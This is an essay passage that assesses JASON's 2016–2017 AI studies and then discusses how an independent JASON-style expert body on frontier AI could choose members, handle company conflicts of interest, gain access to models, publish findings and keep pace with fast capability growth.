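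By JASON's own definition, AGI hasn't arrived. JASON's forecast has still held up badly, because deep learning has brought machines much closer to AGI, and AI is now speeding up AI research itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this as a reason to expect AI systems that do research better than any human team in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. That forecast may well be too aggressive, given Naam's figures, but AGI is no longer a backwater.

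The Jasons described some of the main ingredients of modern language models. In a short passage on language, they explained how to train a network by feeding it sentences one word at a time and having it predict the next word. They saw this as a tool for translation and answering questions. They also thought a shortage of labeled data was perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because the next word is the label, so a network can train on any text. In June 2017, five months after the study came out, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

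The Jasons also put reinforcement learning, in which a computer learns by trying actions and seeing what raises its score, first among the promising areas besides deep learning. That judgment has held up well. Epoch AI, a research organization, found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and reinforcement learning has driven many of the gains in mathematics and coding since then. The Jasons were less confident about the limits of deep learning than their summary suggests. They allowed that a large enough dataset of human activity might someday let a network discuss what people in a photograph were about to do.

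JASON's advice to spend little on AGI probably did less harm than the reasoning behind it. Much of what was called AGI research in 2016 had little to do with the later breakthroughs, so a larger budget might have gone to the wrong projects. And a Pentagon that followed JASON's first recommendation, to watch the fastest-moving areas closely, would have seen language models coming.

### "At best uninformed"

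JASON's harshest judgment was that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It supported this by quoting the AI100 panel, a group of prominent AI researchers, which had found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat. But the panel's finding is much weaker than the claim JASON used it to support. In its fourth question to JASON, the Pentagon had mentioned that many leading AI researchers had signed an open letter about the possible pitfalls of AI.

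A survey from the same year suggests that the Jasons misread the field. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most thought catastrophe was unlikely, but about 70% thought Stuart Russell's argument for why such AI could be dangerous pointed to at least a moderately important problem. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The Jasons couldn't have used the results, which were published after they had finished.

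Concern has since grown among people whose work the Jasons relied on. The Jasons' account of how networks learn goes back to a 1986 paper that Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote, and it draws heavily on a textbook by Yoshua Bengio and others. In May 2023 both men signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton has said that he changed his mind late, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would have told JASON in 2016. The International AI Safety Report, which Newsday covered in early 2025, was more restrained, describing evidence of additional risks as "gradually emerging" and methods for managing them as being at an early stage.

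JASON's idea of autonomy also made the danger look more remote. The Jasons distinguished machines that follow complicated rules from machines that set their own goals, and said that existing weapons were "not even a small step" toward the second kind. A model that spends hours on a task fits neither description well. Someone else gave it the goal, but it works out many of the steps itself, and it could do damage along the way without having set its own goal.

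### Where the errors came from

Part of the problem was that the sponsor asked mostly about the present, such as whether there had been breakthroughs and whether scientists understood enough. It didn't ask what might happen within ten years, or what evidence should change the Pentagon's mind. "No" was often a reasonable answer, but it would soon be out of date.

The Jasons also treated AGI as a small part of one sub-field of AI, with its own researchers and methods. Some of the briefings encouraged this view, such as John Laird's on the "cognitive architecture" approach, which tries to build general intelligence from a design for the whole mind. The Jasons doubted that brain-inspired systems of this general kind were about to make rapid progress, and they were right. But they had defined AGI by what a machine can do, and on that definition any method might achieve it, including deep learning.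 They noticed that successes in AI kept moving the boundary between AI and AGI. They took this as a reason to care less about AGI, though they could just as easily have decided to watch the boundary more closely.

More speakers from industry might have helped, especially from companies that were betting on deep learning to produce AGI. But the Jasons did hear other views, and they thanked the briefers for shaping their perspective. Honglak Lee spoke on deep learning and general intelligence, and the last speaker was Russell, who had signed the open letter and was one of the best-known researchers worried about advanced AI.

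The group's membership is harder to blame. JASON named no authors, so outsiders can't tell how many worked on AI. Many Jasons were physicists, but the technical chapters are detailed and mostly sound, and the AI100 panel of specialists was just as relaxed about the near future. The Jasons did best when they reasoned from how neural networks work, as in the panda example. Their weakest claims repeated what they took to be the opinion of the field.

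### Health care, and then silence

JASON's next study of AI had a narrower subject, health care, and a better question. The government's health IT office (ONC) and another federal health agency, with support from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, asked what AI could realistically do in the field within ten years, according to ONC's *Hype to Reality*. An earlier JASON study of health data had led to a national plan to make medical record systems work together.

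The Jasons reported in December 2017 that the advances in AI for health care were real but depended on good data. Programs already matched dermatologists at detecting skin cancer, and smartphones might someday let people track signs of disease at home. Aftergood, in *JASON: Artificial Intelligence for Health Care* (2018), highlighted their discussion of a $1.5 billion federal project to collect health data from a million volunteers. The project's organizers admitted that removing names could never guarantee privacy. The Jasons also warned about questionable health apps and misinformation. They recommended collecting data from smartphones and about people's environments, and supporting competitions to develop better AI.

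JASON doesn't appear to have published another study devoted to AI since then, though it may have done secret ones. Its latest public judgment on AGI dates from January 2017, whereas it has publicly revisited the aging of plutonium several times.

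## What would a JASON for AI have to copy, and what would it have to change?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a JASON for AI, though there may be one in congressional testimony or an obscure think-tank paper. The well-known proposals for expert advice on AI mostly start from the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) instead. The closest thing to official support is Congress's instruction to the Pentagon to keep using JASON. According to FAS, Congress wanted help with "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security", and advanced AI could plausibly count as one.

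An advisory body for AI would work very differently if it were modeled on JASON rather than the IPCC. The IPCC reviews published research for the world's governments and makes its reports public. JASON answers a specific question for one customer, often using classified material, and the customer decides who reads the answer.

### What people have proposed instead

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, October 2023) called for an IPCC-like panel that would regularly assess what AI can do, where it is heading and what risks it poses, but would have no power to regulate. Three of the seven authors had led AI companies: Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The panel would estimate when AI would reach particular milestones, and would protect intellectual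 property so that companies would be willing to share details. But the proposal's summary leaves open who would choose the members and who would pay, and a panel's independence depends heavily on both.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, with the IPCC and the scientific panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer as possible models. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) recommended that the UN run a broad, slow process that gave every country a voice, and that independent scientists separately write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The worry was that a purely technical UN process would water down the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

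Something like both now exists. Yoshua Bengio chairs the yearly report, most recently the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers have full discretion over the content. They don't make policy recommendations. The senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich and Stuart Russell, who both briefed JASON in 2016. The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

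| | JASON | IPAIS (2023 proposal) | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks members? | Existing members | Left open | Secretary-General nominates, General Assembly appoints | Governments nominate the advisory panel |
| Who pays? | The sponsor of each study | Left open | UN provides the secretariat | UK government provides the secretariat |
| Who sets the questions? | Sponsors, after talking to members | Standing remit: capabilities, risks, timelines | Broad remit from the General Assembly | Broad remit from governments |
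| What can members see? | Secret government material | Whatever companies agree to share | Mostly public evidence | Mostly public evidence |
| Who publishes? | The sponsor, if anyone | The panel | The panel, yearly | The chair and writers, roughly yearly |
| Conflicts of interest? | Members have academic jobs; formal rules unclear | Independence as a principle, no specific rules | Members disclose interests | Senior advisers mostly academic |

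None of the three AI designs copies JASON. A group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, comes closer in spirit. They formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence in September 2026, after OpenAI asked some of them about setting up an external advisory board. Those mathematicians agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited the others to join. The members take no pay and plan to publish their advice. Their first job was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of results, and the company announced the same day that its model had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem and more than 100 other open problems, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Unlike a JASON for AI, however, the group advises companies rather than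 governments.

### Choosing members and questions

The JASON rule most worth copying is that members choose new members. JASON gave up its main sponsor in 2002 to keep that rule. But somebody still has to choose the founders. This was easy for JASON because, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), the group formalized a community of elite physicists who already knew each other. AI researchers, however, disagree sharply about how dangerous their technology is, and a self-selecting group that started with one camp could stay that way for decades. The mathematicians' group has a milder version of this problem, since OpenAI decided whom to approach first. One solution would be for the National Academies to pick the first dozen members for a mix of views and then have no further say.

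A JASON for AI should also recover a freedom that JASON has mostly lost. The founders meant for agencies to bring them broad concerns, from which the Jasons would formulate their own questions, as *Keith Brueckner (1924-2014). A biographical memoir* (2023) recounts. This later caused friction with sponsors. But it might have improved the 2017 AI report, whose sponsor asked mainly about the present. JASON costs roughly $10 million a year, so a group of the same size that kept a fifth of its budget for its own questions would have

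0.2 × $10 million = $2 million,

or about enough for one study at the 2019 price of $1.7 million. A single study a year is not much, but it would have been enough to ask what AI might do by 2027.

### Company experts and company money

In 1960 most of the best physicists were professors with free summers. Many of the people who know how to train a frontier model now work for the companies that build them. A panel of only professors would be more independent but could miss things that are common knowledge inside the companies.

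The most developed answer is in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a response to an early draft of the UN's plans. It proposed barring anyone with current ties to industry or government, including significant consulting income, from the main expert committee. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three with industry ties, and a separate council of company representatives would meet the experts at least three times a year. Companies could then supply information without controlling the conclusions.

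JASON could do much of this by inviting briefers, as it already does. A study of frontier models would need many more speakers from industry than the 2017 report had. It would also need people who had recently left AI companies and could tell when a briefer was leaving something out.

Former employees pose a separate problem because they may still own stock in the company they left. Morse and colleagues would exclude current employees and paid consultants but explicitly allow former employees, and they don't mention stock. Someone who left an AI company last year with $10 million of its stock would seem to qualify, despite having more to lose from an unwelcome finding than many current employees.

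Recusal, where a member sits out a study that touches their interests, only partly fixes this. It works well for a question about one company's model, but a question such as whether governments should require safety tests before release affects every developer, so half the group might have to sit out. A better rule is that members who vote on conclusions hold no shares or options in AI developers and take no money from them. Some stock in private companies is hard to sell, but people who can't sell theirs could still give briefings.

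Disclosure alone is weaker still. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation found close ties between its panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they give people who dislike the findings an easy reason to ignore them. A rule that covers only salaries wouldn't catch these ties.

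Strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates, and pay wouldn't do much to enlarge it. At JASON's 2004 rate, a full six-week summer earned a member

30 × $850 = $25,500.

A professor might accept something like that, but few people would leave an AI company for it. The government could instead hire experts full time. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a larger federal AI center with elite staff, steady funding and separate divisions for evaluations, emergencies and research. Such a center could test models all year, which a summer group can't. But the government would choose its staff, so outsiders would still be useful for checking whether its tests measured what officials thought they did.

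### Getting to see the models

A security clearance lets a JASON member read the government's secrets because the government owns them, but it doesn't give access to a private company's secrets. This is probably the biggest difference between advising on warheads and advising on frontier models, and copying JASON's clearances would do little to address it.

Lack of access already limits what outsiders can learn. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that the NeurIPS conference alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, while evidence on something as basic as how people use AI models remained minimal. A better summary of the published papers wouldn't fill that gap. Even when a company gives evaluators access, they can end up unable to publish what they saw, as METR found at Anthropic.

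Voluntary access is the easiest kind to get, but a company can withdraw it when the questions become unwelcome. Suleyman and colleagues relied on it, and Amodei has since called for independent evaluators to work inside frontier labs, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes an independent body to examine who controls frontier AI, openly acknowledges this weakness. The body would dissolve if no lab or investment fund had taken part after two years.

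A firmer approach is for the sponsor to get access and share it with the advisers. Governments buy a lot of AI and could make inspection by outside experts a condition of purchase. For models they don't buy, they would need a law. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that policymakers should make sure that outside assessors get access and that their scrutiny informs important decisions. The advisers would need no legal powers of their own, because an agency could demand the material and bring them in as contractors.

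In a secure building like JASON's, members could study an unreleased model, its test results and its training records in one place, and leave with only their notes. Companies have a fair claim to keep their training methods from rivals, but not to hide a finding that their safeguards fail, and the contract should set out both points before the study starts. It should also require the final report to list what the members asked for and didn't get, so that a refusal would at least be public.

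Some experts would rather the government not hold this information at all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a 2026 workshop wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help organizations share information about risks. Companies might be more candid with such a body than with an agency that could punish them. But the third party couldn't compel anyone to talk, and it wouldn't have a customer waiting to act on its answer. It seems better suited to collecting reports of accidents than to judging a particular model.

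### Who gets to read the answer

A sponsor has a decent case for keeping a report private when it assesses whether a classified sensor works. The case is much weaker when the report finds that a model used by millions of people can help someone build a biological weapon, or that a company's safety tests are meaningless. The sponsor could also want to suppress such a finding, for example if it had just signed a large contract with that company.

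A JASON for AI should have an advance agreement to publish a public version of every report by a fixed date. The members should write that version themselves, and the government should be able to remove secrets but not embarrassing conclusions. US law already has a model for this. Congress exempted the National Academies from most of the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1997, so their committees can deliberate in private. In return, the Academies have to name the committee members, deal with conflicts of interest and publish the final report. If parts of it have to stay secret, they publish a shorter version.

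The drawback is that officials may ask fewer awkward questions. A JASON for AI could limit this by separating two kinds of study from the start. An agency could get confidential advice about its internal projects, but any study of a model on sale to the public, or of risks to the public, would come with a public version. Agencies would probably try to have studies treated as confidential, so the members, rather than the sponsor, should decide which kind each study is.

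### How fast the answers go out of date

METR's November 2026 estimate was that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a study starts in mid-April, when the members begin to prepare, and the sponsor gets the report on October 1. That is 5.5 months, so the number of doublings is

5.5 / 3.6 ≈ 1.53,

and time horizons grow by a factor of

2^1.53 ≈ 2.9.

If the best model could do 10-hour tasks at the start of the study, the best model at the end could do tasks of about 29 hours. If the sponsor then took a year to release the report, horizons would grow by another factor of

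2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

A JASON study goes out of date mostly while people are arranging it, editing the report and deciding whether anyone else can see it. The six-week summer session covers only about 0.4 of a doubling, or growth of about 30%.

These numbers are rough because they assume that the trend continues, and because the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is only a little less than the growth over a whole study.

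Because AI improves quickly, answers about what the best model can do now go out of date soonest. The answer to "Can AI find serious flaws in our software without expert help?" might change between April and October, and a "no" is especially dangerous because officials may go on relying on it after it stops being true. Advice about which model to buy has the same problem, as do rules that depend on a fixed level of ability.

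Answers to questions about how a system works, or whether an argument is sound, stay useful much longer. The 2017 report's explanation of why engineers can't verify a neural network by reading its weights is still useful, though the networks it described are long outdated. A group could also take six months to decide whether a plan for monitoring AI agents has a basic flaw, because a stronger model won't remove a flaw in the plan's logic. It could take as long to decide what records an agency should keep after an accident.

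How long a forecast stays useful depends on its wording. "AI won't be able to run a cyberattack alone by 2028" could be out of date within months. A conditional forecast, such as "Once a model can do these five things without help, the current defenses won't be enough", stays useful because officials can keep checking whether models can do those five things.

Faster formats would help too. The National Academies recently used a "rapid expert consultation" to examine AI and cybersecurity (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*). Morse and colleagues wanted the UN's working groups to update their findings after six months and to publish drafts before the final versions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further and proposes reports at regular intervals and whenever a project passes a computing threshold or someone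 detects a worrying capability. A JASON for AI could reopen a study on the same triggers and issue a two-page letter if that was enough.

### Starting one in the United States now

The US government has been cutting back on outside scientific advice. According to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026), it has dismissed hundreds of expert advisers since President Trump took office. In January 2026 the Pentagon merged its two main technology panels, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, into a single Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The new board reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office dropped JASON's contract in 2019.

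There is still demand for advice on AI. According to Wasinger and Yang's *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (2026), Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in the fall under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Even in that time, AI models' time horizons would slightly more than double. Some scientists no longer think advice is enough. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body and robust regulation, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026).

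Project Meridian, the Pentagon's newest panel, differs from JASON in almost every way that matters for independence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned the 120-day study of future weapons and technologies on September 30, 2026, and named Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead it. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman 2026, for NPR) reports that Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's weapons company, Anduril, could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. MITRE is managing the study and will write the final report. MITRE has also managed JASON, so its involvement isn't what makes JASON independent.

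The watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sued on November 2. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that Meridian is an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and therefore needs a charter, open meetings and a balanced membership. Meridian had already met at least twice. On November 16 the groups asked the court to halt the panel's work and make the Pentagon preserve its records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*. The panel's recommendations are due by January 28, 2027.

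Before the suit, the Pentagon told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest, but it didn't say whether Musk and Luckey were working as temporary government employees or as contractors. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) found no public response to the suit as of November 3.

The lawsuit over the Pentagon's Project Meridian advisory committee could matter for any future JASON for AI. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), POGO's Scott Amey complained that the Pentagon was presenting Meridian as "some kind of contractor-like service". Agriculture Department officials described JASON in much the same way in 2019. The description fits JASON better, because no cabinet secretary picks its members. But if an agency set up a new AI group and chose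 its founders, a court could easily decide that the group looked more like Meridian. Congress could settle the matter in advance by giving the group its own rules in law, as it did for the National Academies.
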